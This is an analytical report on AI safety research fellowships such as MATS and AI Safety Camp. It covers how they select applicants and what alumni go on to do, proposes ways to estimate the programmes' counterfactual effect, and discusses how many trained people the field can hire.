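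All the information in an application together explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' ratings in those rounds. The true figures are probably lower, because each comes from a model with several predictors and fewer than 70 fellows, which will fit some of the noise. The ratings are also crude. Mentors graded fellows separately on subject knowledge, execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission, but the four grades mostly rose and fell together, which suggests that mentors were recording one general impression. A fellow's project and fit with the mentor must account for some of the variation that applications don't explain.

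References have similar limits. Having a referee from an AI safety organisation helped an applicant's chances more than having any other kind, but it predicted mentors' ratings only modestly, and most of that relationship disappeared once other information was included. Such references also favour people who already know someone in the field. Outside AI safety, *Signals of Success* (Elliott and Kuncel, 2026) followed 4,221 people for five to ten years after their teachers had recommended them. The teachers' ratings correlated at 0.42 with performance at college but only 0.16 with performance at work. Referees may be better at predicting performance in settings they know well.

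### First impressions of junior researchers

Experienced researchers also misjudge newcomers they have met. Lawrence Chan's *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy* (2023) includes informal data from an anonymous senior researcher, who listed 60 junior people they had met before 2021, all already motivated by AI safety. The researcher guessed how promising each had seemed at the time on a 10-point scale, then rated how promising each seemed now, often after looking up what the person had done since.

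The average change was 0.05 points, so the researcher had been neither too harsh nor too generous overall. But the standard deviation of the changes was 1.37, which is large given that most ratings fell between 5 and 8. If the changes followed a bell curve, nearly half of the 60 moved by more than a point. Of the two people who now seemed most promising, one had first seemed somewhat above average and the other below average.

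The first ratings are one researcher's judgments, reconstructed from memory years later. Hindsight usually makes people overestimate how well they predicted an outcome, so the real first impressions may have been even less accurate. Still, the pattern fits the MATS results and several careers in Chan's article. At a workshop in 2015, an organiser told Chan that he probably wasn't good enough at maths to contribute. Beth Barnes nearly lost jobs twice, but by the time Chan wrote the article she was running a respected project on testing AI models. Because these stories come from people who succeeded, they show that a rejection can be wrong but not how often rejections are right.

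An applicant who won a place for autumn 2026 describes being similarly lucky in *My MATS 11.0 application experience* (2026). They had published in mathematics and automated planning but had no machine-learning experience to put on a CV. They did badly on a coding test, and were rejected by eight of the nine streams they applied to and by two other fellowships. The ninth stream, run by OpenAI's safety team, accepted them after a 25-minute interview.

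This person spent 35 to 40 hours on the process, more than half of it writing about 4,500 words for the nine streams. They thought 24 hours would be enough for most people, including six to prepare for interviews. If each of the 804 people who reached mentors in the summer had spent 18 hours, leaving out interview preparation, the total would be about 14,500 hours, most of them producing nothing that anyone else can use. That is a quarter of the time that 120 fellows spend on research in 12 weeks.

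### Choosing people by their work

Fellowships can also test applicants by having them do research. *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (yeedrag, 2025) describes a five-hour test for the Astra fellowship, which shares some of its application process with MATS. Applicants to Astra's empirical track receive a topic, form hypotheses, run experiments and prepare a 30-minute presentation. *Neel Nanda MATS applications open due Aug 29* (2025) describes a longer test, in which applicants choose an interpretability problem, spend about 12 hours on it, and write up what they learned. The best applicants then go through a training phase before Nanda makes a final choice.

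A 12-hour task resembles the job much more closely than a CV does. It also takes applicants far more time, which is hard on people with jobs or families, and somebody has to read the results. It would be wasteful as a first screen of 2,200 people. It makes more sense for the few hundred whom a quicker screen cannot separate, especially if it replaces some of the essays. Part-time programmes like SPAR offer a longer trial, after which a mentor who has seen three months of someone's work can write an informed reference.

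Better selection may have limited benefits. Over four rounds in which the number of applicants grew and MATS began to centralise its review, mentors' average ratings of fellows stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10. Mentors may grade fellows against one another, which would hide any improvement. But if most applicants near the cut-off would do about equally well, adding mentors would help more than refining applicants' scores.

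### What mentors pass on

A course like BlueDot Impact's teaches material already organised into readings and exercises that a facilitator can prepare for. In research, nobody knows the answer in advance, and a beginner may spend weeks on an experiment that an expert would have dropped after a day. Mentors can help a fellow choose a question small enough to answer, notice when a result is probably a bug, and decide when to give up. They also know which problems other researchers care about and which unpublished attempts have failed.

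MATS relies on outside experts to identify good mentors because its staff cannot judge every branch of the field. For one round, 12 advisers reviewed the mentor applications.

In some streams, mentors assign the project. In the largest stream, dozens of researchers from Anthropic, Redwood Research, OpenAI and elsewhere pitch project ideas at the start. Fellows then have about a week to try out the ones they like before stating their preferences, and they start work with a mentor in the second week.

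After that, fellows can expect at least an hour a week with their mentor, which could be as little as 12 hours over 12 weeks. Many mentors also answer questions online or hold group meetings, and the Alignment Research Center often gives its fellows two or three hours a week. MATS also employs research managers, who meet most fellows weekly, help them when they are stuck, and remind them of deadlines. Fellows write a research plan about halfway through and present a poster at the end.

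Twelve weeks is short for a research project, so about three-quarters of MATS fellows stay for an extension of six to twelve months. To get one, they need their mentor's support and good reviews from people who don't know whose work they are assessing. By then MATS has seen the applicants do research, and it recently accepted about 80% of them. Extensions account for roughly 60% of all the time fellows spend at MATS.

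People who stayed on for an extension published more. The site's publication records cover four rounds, numbered 5.0, 6.0, 7.0 and 8.0, and their extensions, numbered 5.1, 6.1, 7.1 and 8.1.

| Round | Published, main programme only | Published, with extension |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 54% | 76% |
| 6 | 62% | 94% |
| 7 | 70% | 80% |
| 8 | 48% | 63% |

In the 2024 MATS extension, 75% of the 36 fellows published something, counting forum posts and code, according to *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective*. The extension probably helps people finish their papers, but MATS also tends to offer it to those whose work is going well.

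### What MATS alumni report

In 2024, MATS surveyed people from its first four programmes, which ran from late 2021 to summer 2023. It got 72 replies, a response rate of 46%. Of those who replied, 78% were working on alignment, the part of AI safety concerned with making models pursue the goals their developers intend. This included 49% with a job or internship and 29% doing independent research, a category that may include both people with well-funded projects and people between jobs.

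People with good news are more likely to answer such a survey. The true share could be anywhere from 36%, if none of the alumni who didn't answer were working on alignment, to 90%, if all of them were. It is probably well inside that range, and MATS now says that 75% of its pre-2026 alumni work in the field. These figures don't show how many of them would have entered the field without MATS.

Among MATS alumni, 82% called the other fellows the most valuable part of the programme or a significant part of its value, and 72% said the same of mentorship. About 63% had met a research collaborator through MATS. Mentors who were inexperienced or very short of time were generally the least useful. One alumnus said the main benefit was a better understanding of the field, gained through "an osmosis process" from seminars, peers and conversations at parties. That process is hard to reproduce online,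 which is perhaps the best argument for paying to house everyone in Berkeley or London.

A few had complaints. One person came away feeling that they had no place in the AI safety community and became less involved. Another thought they might have become a better engineer by staying in their old job.

A second survey, in the third quarter of 2025, drew 123 replies, but no response rate is given. The selection site tabulates 106 of them, with counts of what alumni thought MATS had done for them.

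| Benefit | People who named it |
|---|---|
| More research or technical skill | 32 |
| A stronger CV | 30 |
| Professional connections | 24 |
| A reference from a mentor | 21 |
| One-to-one support from MATS staff | 13 |
| Other | 6 |

Skills narrowly rank first in this table, although according to the text beside it, connections and credentials dominate and alumni mention skills less often. Combining CVs, connections and references would make the text right, since together they have 75 mentions, but some people may have named more than one. Skills were also ahead in the 2024 survey. When MATS asked alumni who had got past a first interview how the programme had helped, 49% mentioned skills and 38% mentioned a record that employers could easily recognise.

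A fellowship that makes someone a better researcher adds to the field's good research, whereas one that mainly gives them a stronger CV and a reference may help them win a job that another capable person would otherwise have had. That can still be useful, because a mentor who has worked with someone for 12 weeks can give an employer better evidence than an application form can.

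## Whether the programmes cause the careers they report

Suppose a selective fellowship has a high placement rate, with 75 of its 100 participants working in AI safety two years later. The fellowship may have picked people who would have got such jobs anyway.

Say that 55 of these 100 people would have entered the field without the fellowship. Its effect on careers is then 20 people, not 75. The field may gain fewer than 20, because other candidates wanted the same jobs. If half of the 20 jobs would have gone to someone equally good, the field gains ten workers. In general:

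Net gain = N × (p₁ − p₀) × (1 − r)

A programme's placement rate can overstate its effect, because some participants would have found the same kind of work without it, and someone equally good would have filled some of the remaining jobs. Suppose a fellowship costs $50,000 per place and three-quarters of its participants find jobs in the field. It spends about $67,000 per placement. If, after both adjustments, it adds only one worker to the field for every ten participants, it spends $500,000 per additional worker.

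Programmes publish p₁. Estimating p₀ takes a comparison group, and estimating r takes information from employers.

### What the programmes publish

In 2026 Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist new to AI safety, audited what 17 training programmes publish about their results. The programmes included AI Safety Camp, BlueDot Impact, SPAR, ARENA, MATS, Horizon and Anthropic's fellowship. Thomas-Walters used AI to find the figures, then checked each one against the live page.

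| What the programme publishes | Programmes out of 17 |
|---|---|
| A comparison group or a follow-up of rejected applicants | 0 |
| Outcome measures chosen before a round began | 0 |
| The response rate of the survey behind its claims | 2 |
| Caveats beside its headline figure | 2 |
| A full cost per outcome | 1 |

Programmes that discuss their counterfactual effect at all rely on participants' own estimates of it. Yet funders have put at least $70 million into such programmes, by Thomas-Walters's count, and the programmes already have scores and contact details for the people they rejected. Thomas-Walters acknowledges that most are small and have no evaluation staff.

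Some of the highest placement rates appear only in advertising. LASR Labs, a research fellowship, gives its figure of 90% in recruitment posts, and the Talos Fellowship gives its figure of 70% (58 of 83 alumni) in an appeal for donations. Several organisations give different figures in different places.

BlueDot Impact says 25% of its graduates get "impactful roles", but it doesn't define these roles or say how many graduates the percentage is based on. The percentage depends on who is counted. If 1,000 people start a course, 700 finish, 300 answer a survey and 75 of those report a new role, the 75 are 25% of those who answered, 11% of those who finished and 7.5% of those who started. None of these percentages would show how many of the 75 would not have got the role without the course.

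MATS publishes more information than most programmes, and its 2024 alumni survey asked whether respondents' publications would have happened without it. 78% thought theirs "possibly" or "probably" would not have. Those two answers differ a lot, and combining them hides how many people gave the more confident one. Only 10% thought MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months, 14% said one to six months, and 8% thought it had made the publication much better.

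Thomas-Walters considers it more revealing that 30% of alumni said they would have come to MATS unpaid. People that motivated are the most likely to have entered the field anyway, so MATS may be measuring how well it selects people and presenting this as the effect of its training. But their answer can also be read in MATS's favour, because someone might give up three months' pay for a mentor and colleagues they can't get anywhere else.

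The publication records give better evidence of a selection effect. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* used application data to predict which fellows would later publish. When a randomly chosen fellow who published was compared with one who didn't, the model gave the one who published a higher chance about 72 to 78% of the time, although the small samples probably make it look more accurate than it is. In the two latest rounds, the best predictor was the fellow's publication record when they applied. Some of what alumni achieve could therefore be predicted before they arrived, though this doesn't show how much MATS added.

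### The outside assessment of AI Safety Camp

AI Safety Camp, which runs on $60,000 to $300,000 a year, is the only one of the 17 programmes to have commissioned an outside assessment and published it in full. Thomas-Walters thought better-funded programmes tended to share fewer details. Ryan Kidd of MATS replied that the camp commissioned the study because it was struggling to raise money, and that MATS, the richest of these programmes, tries to share a lot of data. The camp's appeals to potential donors support his first point, since they cited a preliminary result of the study when the camp was close to shutting down.

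Arb Research looked up 101 attendees of three online camps for its *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*, published in early 2024. Of these, 21 had published nothing on AI before the camp but had published something since, not counting their camp project. Arb then removed those with earlier research experience in AI or a related field, which left eight who had plausibly changed direction.

Arb also surveyed alumni, and 24 replied. Four said the camp had been pivotal in getting them to start alignment research, and eight said it had nudged them along a path they were already on. If the camp was pivotal for none of those who didn't reply, it was pivotal for four out of 249.

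Dividing the camp's budget per 100 participants by each of these rates gives the following costs.

| Basis | Conversion rate | Cost per new researcher at $60,000 | Cost at $300,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New publications after the camp | 20.8% | $2,900 | $14,400 |
| Plausible change of career | 7.9% | $7,600 | $37,900 |
| Called the camp pivotal, all alumni counted | 1.6% | $37,400 | $186,800 |

Arb estimated a rate of 5 to 10%, with 70% confidence, and a cost of roughly $12,000 to $30,000 per new researcher. It compared this cost with about $80,000 for a year's grant to an existing researcher. With eight people in 101, sampling error alone would allow a rate of anywhere from 4 to 15%.

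A bigger problem is that Arb compared people only with their own past. People who apply to a research camp before publishing anything are often about to start publishing anyway. Arb acknowledged that the camp draws people who are already interested, and that some who seem to have changed course may not have needed the camp to do so. Two of Arb's directors were also camp alumni, and the organisers commented on the report before publication. Arb disclosed both facts, and the report's author, Sam Holton, had expected to find almost no real changes of career.

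### Pricing research in quality-adjusted years

A cost per researcher treats every researcher as equally valuable. Center for AI Safety's *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (2023) tried to do better by estimating quality-adjusted research years, or QARYs. One QARY is 2,000 hours of work done now by an average research scientist at peak productivity, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness. The model adds up a participant's work over 60 years:

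QARYs per participant = type × ability × ∫ (labour × relevance × productivity × time discount × chance of still working in AI) dt

A professor counts as ten scientists, and an engineer or doctoral student counts as a tenth of a scientist. The benefit of a programme is the total with the programme minus the total without it.

In the Center's simplest example, a programme spends $100,000 on 100 average scientists who were all working on irrelevant topics. It gives each a 1% chance of moving to adversarial robustness for the next 60 years. That produces 100 × 60 × 0.01 = 60 QARYs, or 600 per million dollars.

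The Center then applied the model to three events for machine-learning professionals: a social and a workshop at a conference, and a prize for detecting trojans (hidden behaviours that someone has planted in an AI system). It added its assumptions in stages.

| Assumptions included | Social | Workshop | Prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost and number of participants | 34,000 | 3,100 | 1,800 |
| Also type of researcher | 77,000 | 6,500 | 690 |
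| Also relevance of their topics | 394,000 | 47,000 | 5,500 |
| Also productivity, people leaving AI, and time discount | 29,000 | 3,300 | 390 |

All figures are QARYs per million dollars. By the same method, paying a talented scientist to work on trojans for a year yields 170.

The social's result looks much less impressive per guest. The event cost $5,200, or about $15 a guest, which implies roughly 350 guests, and the model's estimate works out to about 0.4 QARYs each. The Center counted anyone who stayed longer than about five minutes as a guest. Nobody measured whether guests changed their research afterwards. The model assumes a very slight average shift in topic, gives extra weight to professors, and adds up the shift over whole careers.

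The time discount greatly reduces the totals. The Center valued research 20% less for each year of delay, mainly because early work can influence a young field more. At that rate, ten years of research are worth about 4.5 years done now. But the last set of adjustments reduced the results for all three events by a factor of about 14, so their ranking did not change.

Relevance affects the results even more. In the model, a guaranteed move to a topic ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness is worth as much as a 1% chance of moving to one a thousand times as relevant. The Center noted that switching between two plausible views about relevance could change a result by more than a factor of 1,000.

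Holton tried converting the AI Safety Camp estimate into the same unit. Ten years of work for $30,000 gives 333 QARYs per million dollars. Applying the 20% discount and assuming that only half of the recruits become scientists lowers this to about 75. If they also take three years to get started, it falls below 40. These changes cut the estimate by nearly nine-tenths, though none of them reflects new evidence about the camp.

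The Center described its inputs as first-pass guesses, and they date from a time when the field had only several hundred people. Its results are now mostly of historical interest, but future studies could still usefully follow its recommendation to compare participants' research before and after a programme with that of a control population.

### Comparing people near the cut-off

Some people in the field doubted that anyone could find such a population. Jamie Bernardi, who had run BlueDot's AI safety courses, wrote in 2024 that organisers will never know which steps people took because of their course, since the people who enrol are already interested. In January of that year, Chris Clay, who had gathered over 600 alumni profiles from nine fellowships, asked for help finding out how many alumni would have entered the field anyway. Thomas-Walters could find nobody who had taken up the request.

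Thomas-Walters proposes a regression discontinuity study, which uses the programmes' own near-miss applicants. If one plots the share of applicants who later work in AI safety against their application scores, it will probably rise gradually, because stronger applicants do better with or without a fellowship. If the fellowship itself helps, there should also be a sudden jump at the cut-off. The study estimates the size of that jump:

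Y = a + τD + b(S − c) + gD(S − c) + error

Y is 1 if the person works full-time on AI safety 18 months after the decision, and 0 otherwise. S is the application score and c is the cut-off. D is 1 for people who were admitted and 0 for the rest. The terms with b and g let the line slope differently on each side of c. The estimate of interest is τ, the jump at c. If τ is 0.15, admission raises the chance of working full-time on AI safety 18 months later by 15 percentage points for people at the cut-off.

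The method assumes that people just above and just below the line are otherwise alike. Dunning explains in a textbook chapter that assignment very close to a threshold may be as good as random. This is plausible for fellowships because nobody can rank similar applicants very accurately. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* calls fine distinctions among the top fifth "largely guesswork".

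Research on schools shows why the comparison is worth making. Abdulkadiroglu and colleagues studied New York City schools that had received an A in the city's assessments. Some of these schools chose pupils by their records and others used lotteries. The lottery schools raised achievement, but the selective schools, including some of the highest-performing in their district, had no measurable effect. Their pupils were already able when they arrived and continued to do well, so nobody could have discovered the lack of measurable effect from the schools' results alone. Mentoring in a fellowship may still work where selective teaching didn't.

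The study would need little new data. Programmes already have the scores, and researchers can often find people's jobs and publications online. Thomas-Walters points out that applicants gave their information for a different purpose, so a programme would need their consent or a documented legal justification to use it.

MATS would be a harder case than this description suggests because it has no single final score. Each stream ranks its own applicants, according to MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* A researcher could set each stream's cut-off at its last offer and combine the streams. The 63 people on the waiting list for summer 2026 are an obvious comparison group, because mentors wanted them too.

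Rejected applicants also reapply. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that 569 of about 2,200 applicants that summer had applied before. If many people who narrowly missed the cutoff get in later, simply comparing them with those who narrowly made it will understate the programme's effect. The usual correction is to divide the jump at the cutoff in the share who go into safety careers by the jump in the share who take part. For example, if 90% of those just above the cutoff eventually take part, and 10% of those just below, a 12-point jump in careers implies an effect of 12 ÷ 0.8 = 15 points for the people whose participation depended on the decision. When people who narrowly missed the cutoff join a different fellowship, the study compares MATS with that fellowship for them, instead of with no training.

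### How many people such a study needs

Suppose a programme can trace 60 applicants just above its cut-off and 60 just below. If 80% of those admitted and 60% of those rejected now work in AI safety, the gap is 20 points. Its standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/60 + 0.6 × 0.4/60), or 8.2 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 36 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap.

If instead 70% of the rejected applicants work in the field, the gap is 10 points and the interval runs from −5 to 25, so the programme might have a large effect or none. A study of this size would detect a true effect of 20 points about 69% of the time, but an effect of 10 points only 25% of the time.

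Pooling helps because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size. Pooling five such programmes would put 300 people on each side, which would narrow the interval for a 10-point gap to between 3 and 17 points and raise the chance of detecting the effect to about 80%. But the result would be an average, so it couldn't show which programmes were working.

These calculations use a plain comparison of the two groups. The full equation also estimates a slope on each side, so it needs about four times as many people for the same precision if their scores are evenly spread. With 60 people on each side, it would usually miss even a 20-point effect. A small programme would therefore have to use the plain comparison, which Thomas-Walters suggests as a fallback. This will slightly overstate the programme's effect, because the people admitted had slightly better scores to begin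 with.

A commenter from the Centre for Effective Altruism worried that people would take a failure to detect an effect as proof that a programme doesn't work. That would be a serious mistake, because one small study could easily miss an effect large enough to justify the cost. For example, a fellowship that raises the chance of a ten-year career by 10 percentage points adds an average of one year of work per fellow. At Arb's estimate of $80,000 for a year of research, a place costing $50,000 would be good value, provided that someone equally good would not have filled the job anyway.

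The study also provides little evidence about the strongest applicants. A commenter from ML4Good, which runs AI safety training, said the organisation runs each course mostly for the best three participants, who often achieve more than the other 12 combined. The commenter from the Centre for Effective Altruism similarly worried that one person in a group of 60 might account for about half of its impact. Thomas-Walters replied to the Centre's commenter that the most impressive applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help, so the programme may make more difference to those near the cut-off. Either could be right. Angrist and Rokkanen showed in *Wanna Get Away?* how to estimate effects further from a cut-off using other information that predicts the outcome, but this requires stronger assumptions. A study at the cut-off is best suited to deciding whether to expand a programme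 from 60 places to 70.

### The debate with MATS

Kidd's main reply to the audit was that MATS aims to get talented people into AI safety careers as fast as possible, even if some of them would have got there without it. It deliberately chooses the strongest applicants. MATS pays less and is less prestigious than a job at a leading safety organisation, so he presumes that anyone with such an offer would take it. This is a reasonable argument that fellows had nothing better available at the time, but they might still have found a job six months later.

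Thomas-Walters answered that a cut-off study can measure speed too, because the date of a person's first job in the field is usually public. Suppose the share of admitted people working in the field exceeds the share of near-misses by 30 percentage points after six months, 25 after a year, 15 after 18 months and 5 after two years. If each gap lasts half a year, the programme has added (0.30 + 0.25 + 0.15 + 0.05) × 0.5 = 0.375 years of work per person, or four and a half months. Someone who checked only after two years would conclude that it had done almost nothing.

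Kidd also said that Coefficient Giving had investigated MATS's impact in detail several times without publishing the investigations. He wasn't convinced that an independent study would be better, since Coefficient Giving employs most of the experienced grantmakers in AI safety, and judging research requires technical knowledge. Researchers still disagree, for example, about whether training models on human feedback has made AI safer.

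That kind of expertise is necessary for judging whether a fellow's research was valuable, but much less so for checking whether narrowly rejected applicants found jobs. Critics also pointed out that choosing between grants, as a funder does, is different from measuring a programme's effect, and that nobody else can check an unpublished analysis. Kidd later said that he would prefer a capable independent team and would like the field to have one, though suitable people are hard to hire.

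He objected more firmly to another commenter's suggestion that MATS randomise admission among its best applicants for one round. He thinks AGI may be only a few years away, so choosing even slightly worse fellows would waste mentors' time when it matters most. Mentors are unpaid and can refuse to work with people they didn't choose. The most important results also take 6 to 18 months to appear.

These are good reasons not to randomise a whole round, but they don't apply to Thomas-Walters's proposal, which would use decisions that MATS has already made. If MATS wanted an experiment, it could hold a lottery only among applicants a mentor considered equally good.

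The commenter who suggested randomising also distrusts retrospective studies, because a programme could analyse its data privately and publish only a favourable result. Publishing an analysis plan before anyone sees the data would make this harder, as would having someone classify people's careers without knowing who had been admitted.

ML4Good responded to the audit by publishing an assessment it had previously shown only to a funder. The assessment includes a response rate, a full cost per outcome and caveats. It has no comparison group, but ML4Good plans to add one for its next cohort.

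### Whether someone else would have done the job

Even a perfect study of applicants would not reveal r, the share of jobs that someone equally good would otherwise have filled. r probably varies a lot between kinds of work. Weronika Żurek's *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* finds a strong supply of young technical researchers and a shortage of senior people who can supervise them. Żurek estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows will finish research programmes in 2026, about as many people as work in the whole field. A commenter on *A Complete Overview of Our AI Safety Talent Pipelines* argued that an employer with 300 to 500 applicants for a post must turn away many who are about as capable as the person it hires.

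But a long list of applicants doesn't prove that many of them could do the job. Julian Hazell's *Why I'm excited about AI safety talent development initiatives* (2025), written from a funder's perspective, describes important institutions competing fiercely for a small pool of qualified people. If Hazell is right, r is low for those posts, and a programme that produces one more qualified person adds nearly a full worker.

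The runner-up for a job may also find another one in the field. A reader of Arb's assessment made a similar point about grants, that one more excellent project displaces the weakest project that would otherwise have been funded, not the next-best one. If the number of jobs is fixed, a new person likewise displaces the weakest person who would have been hired, so the field gains the difference between their contributions, which could be large.

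The number of jobs is also not entirely fixed, since some alumni create new ones. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told MATS that Apollo would not exist without the programme. The founders of Timaeus, another research group, thought something like their research agenda would have appeared anyway, but more than a year later. These are again participants' own judgments, but a handful of such cases could matter more than dozens of ordinary placements.

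Fellowships can also save employers time by screening candidates. Thomas-Walters accepted that this is a real service, even when the person hired would have entered the field anyway.

The only evidence Thomas-Walters found from the employers' side came from 80,000 Hours, which reported 15 cases of an organisation hiring a candidate it had not otherwise been considering. It would be fairly easy to collect more. When an organisation hires a programme's alumnus, someone could ask the hiring manager who the other finalists were and what the organisation would have done if the alumnus had not applied.

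## Where trained people go and what limits hiring

Most people who finish one of the better-known fellowships seem to stay in AI safety, at least at first. The widest evidence comes from Chris Clay, who looked at 647 people from nine fellowships that can lead directly to a job, including MATS, GovAI, ERA, Pivotal and Talos. Clay estimated that roughly 80% worked in AI safety, the same share that MATS reported for its pre-2025 alumni. About 4.5%, or around 30 people, worked at frontier AI companies but not on their safety teams.

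Clay produced these estimates quickly and asked readers to treat them as a rough guide. He used AI tools to extract career information, then judged by eye whether each job counted as AI safety, without a formal definition. Weronika Żurek, who reviewed the published evidence on hiring in April 2026, doubts that the true share across all such fellowships is much above 80% and sees several reasons it might be lower, particularly for short or remote programmes.

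One reader of Clay's analysis asked which companies and roles the 4.5% had gone to, since a fellowship does harm if it trains people who then help build more dangerous models. The 4.5% figure excludes everyone who joined a company's safety team, and some people object to those jobs too.

Clay also found that 139 people, or 21.5%, had done more than one fellowship.

| Fellowship | People | Did another one before | Did another one after |
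|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 218 | 15.1% | 6.9% |
| GovAI | 118 | 12.7% | 10.2% |
| ERA | 84 | 9.5% | 20.2% |
| Pivotal | 67 | 11.9% | 14.9% |
| Talos | 62 | 17.7% | 19.4% |
| All nine | 647 | 12.4% | 11.1% |

People seem to go from ERA to other programmes, while MATS is more often the last one they do. Only one person in eight had done a fellowship beforehand. Clay thought it inefficient that over 10% went on to another fellowship at a similar level. A commenter disagreed, saying that some people need six months rather than three to change careers. It would be more worrying if people did another fellowship because they couldn't find a job, but the profiles don't show their reasons. The share who will eventually do another is probably higher than 11.1%, because some of the 647 were still on their first.

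### Absorption capacity

An 80% rate will be hard to sustain. If 2,000 to 2,500 fellows finish in 2026, as Żurek expects, 80% of them would be 1,600 to 2,000 people. A field of 2,000 to 3,000 people that grows by 21 to 40% a year adds only about 400 to 1,200 jobs. Some fellows will return to university or start another fellowship, some will replace people who leave, and the recent jump in funding may have sped up hiring. But unless the field is now growing much faster than before, a smaller share of fellows will find work in it.

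Absorption capacity sets the limit:

Entrants per year = the smaller of (qualified applicants) and (supervised places)

Supervised places = supervisors × newcomers each can take on per year

Different kinds of work have different limits on hiring. Suppose a field has 150 senior researchers who can each take on two newcomers a year, and 900 qualified applicants for those 300 places. It also has 100 openings for generalists but only 20 qualified applicants. The field will take in 300 junior researchers and 20 generalists. Training 100 more generalists would add 80 people, while training 100 more junior researchers would add nobody because their places are already full. Finding 20 more senior researchers would make room for 40 more juniors.

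### Too few supervisors

In the last quarter of 2025, MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, mostly about technical work. They described many talented juniors and too few senior people to supervise them. An organisation may have money to hire more staff but be unable to use it, because each senior researcher can mentor only a few people well.

Employers therefore look for people who need hardly any supervision. They also put great weight on whether someone they trust has worked with the candidate, because a bad hire takes up the time of scarce supervisors. This makes a fellowship valuable as a long job interview, but it excludes capable people whom no trusted researcher knows. Some larger organisations had people who could supervise, but internal headcount rules stopped them from hiring.

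The interviewees disagreed about how to test candidates. Some thought three months was too short to tell an independent researcher from someone who does well only under close supervision. Others wanted four-week trials, which would produce less research but test four or five times as many people. Several wanted mentors to fill in a standard evaluation of each fellow, including their judgment, speed and independence, because referees praise everyone in ordinary academic references. These changes would help employers choose better but wouldn't directly increase the number of supervisors.

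Hiring more research managers might free up senior researchers' time, because managers can take over planning and routine guidance and leave the senior researchers to judge the science. Żurek points out that a good research manager doesn't have to be a great researcher, so the field can hire people who would never lead a research agenda.

MATS Research describes its findings as a synthesis of impressions and doesn't report how many people expressed each view. MATS also benefits if people believe fellowships are essential to hiring. Still, its main finding is unflattering to a programme that trains juniors, and Żurek came to the same conclusion in a wider review, although that review relied heavily on MATS's publications.

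A shortage of mentors doesn't fully explain why fellowships are so selective. Żurek found that many accept fewer than 3% of applicants, compared with 5.7% at MATS in summer 2026, and that many leave some places empty. Either few applicants are good enough or the programmes can't identify those who are. Application scores only weakly predict mentors' later ratings, so the second explanation is probably part of the reason. Żurek suggests that programmes refer their best rejected applicants to one another, perhaps straight to the interview stage, which would take little effort.

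### Generalists, grantmakers and people who know government

A shortage of qualified applicants limits hiring for generalist jobs. Kairos and Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, spoke with about 30 leaders of organisations over six months in 2025 and 2026. Research jobs often attracted dozens of qualified people. Other jobs drew hundreds of applications, but often five or fewer came from people who met the core requirements of general competence, strong commitment to the mission and good knowledge of AI safety.

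Training is just as skewed towards research. Kairos and Constellation counted about 20 research fellowships but only about seven for other work, which they expected to train around 300 people in 2026. Aspiring researchers can take a BlueDot course, then ARENA, SPAR and MATS, and gather evidence of their ability along the way. Someone who wants to become a programme manager typically runs a student group and hopes to be noticed.

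Organisations can hire accountants and lawyers from outside the field fairly easily, but find it harder to fill jobs such as programme manager or chief of staff, which require judging which projects and people matter. Senior operations staff are especially scarce. Żurek describes a choice between committed juniors and experienced people who don't share the mission. A vacancy at this level can limit research hiring, because a good head of operations may allow an organisation to hire several more researchers.

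Some of this shortage may come from how employers choose candidates. In interviews with 18 experienced professionals trying to enter the field and seven people involved in hiring, five of the seven described questions about values that in practice tested familiarity with the community, such as which events a person had attended and whether they knew the vocabulary. People with 15 years' experience elsewhere will do badly on these questions. One candidate went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team, and many experienced people will find another job before such a long process ends.

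One experienced employer in the field preferred insiders because a technical person can learn to manage, but an ordinary manager can't learn enough about the technology to set priorities. That is a good reason to want technical knowledge in someone who directs research, but a much less convincing one for someone who runs a fellowship's housing and budget.

The Generator Residency is the most direct response. Kairos and Constellation planned it for 15 to 30 people from June to August 2026. Residents pitch a project, such as a conference or a recruiting service for small organisations, and carry it out with a budget and a mentor. Some can stay for another three months. The organisers hope that most residents who want a job will be working full-time at an impactful organisation within 12 months, so nobody can fully judge the results until the second half of 2027. Even 30 hires would be few for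 the hundreds of organisations competing for them, but existing programmes had led to only five to ten hires a year in field-building.

Grantmakers are even scarcer. Żurek cites an estimate that only 30 to 60 people worldwide work on AI safety grants. Funders' expected budgets for 2026 total roughly $1.7 billion, with some double counting, so each grantmaker would have to place about $30 million to $60 million in a year. Longview Philanthropy grew from four grantmakers to ten in a year, and Coefficient Giving's technical safety team tripled, but growing faster might make their decisions worse.

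People disagree about whether grantmakers need long experience. 80,000 Hours recommends becoming an expert in a field first, but Julian Hazell started at Coefficient Giving straight after graduate school. A grantmaker who spoke to Żurek defended hiring young people because experienced safety researchers usually have something more valuable to do. The same grantmaker thought political advocacy experience teaches less than outsiders suppose, since advocates rarely find out which of their actions worked. This person had also entered grantmaking early in their career, and the argument about advocacy suits a profession accused of knowing little about it.

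Policy organisations want people who know how governments work, which is hard to learn by reading. MATS Research's interviewees met many technically strong candidates who didn't know which agencies existed or how a legislature differs from the executive. They recommended placing people in congressional offices and agencies, much as Horizon does. Citizenship rules, security clearances and the need to live in Washington or Brussels further reduce the number of candidates. Yet a public-health specialist with more than 20 years in government reports that several people in AI safety dismissed former officials as too rigid for the field. Fewer interviews covered policy jobs than technical ones, and Żurek thinks the evidence on hiring is thinner for policy than for any other part of the field.

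### What AI does to junior jobs

Junior researchers have traditionally learned by doing the parts of a project that a senior researcher could specify but had no time for, such as writing code, running experiments and plotting results. AI agents now do much of this work.

The employers MATS Research interviewed in late 2025 thought AI was raising the standard for newcomers. Experienced engineers noticed when an AI agent had designed a program badly and told it what to change, while juniors tended to accept code that somebody had to rewrite later. Most employers still wanted people who could run experiments quickly within an existing research agenda, but they expected demand for junior technical work to fall within two to five years. Most of the technical organisations thought that people who can start new lines of research would become more valuable within two years.

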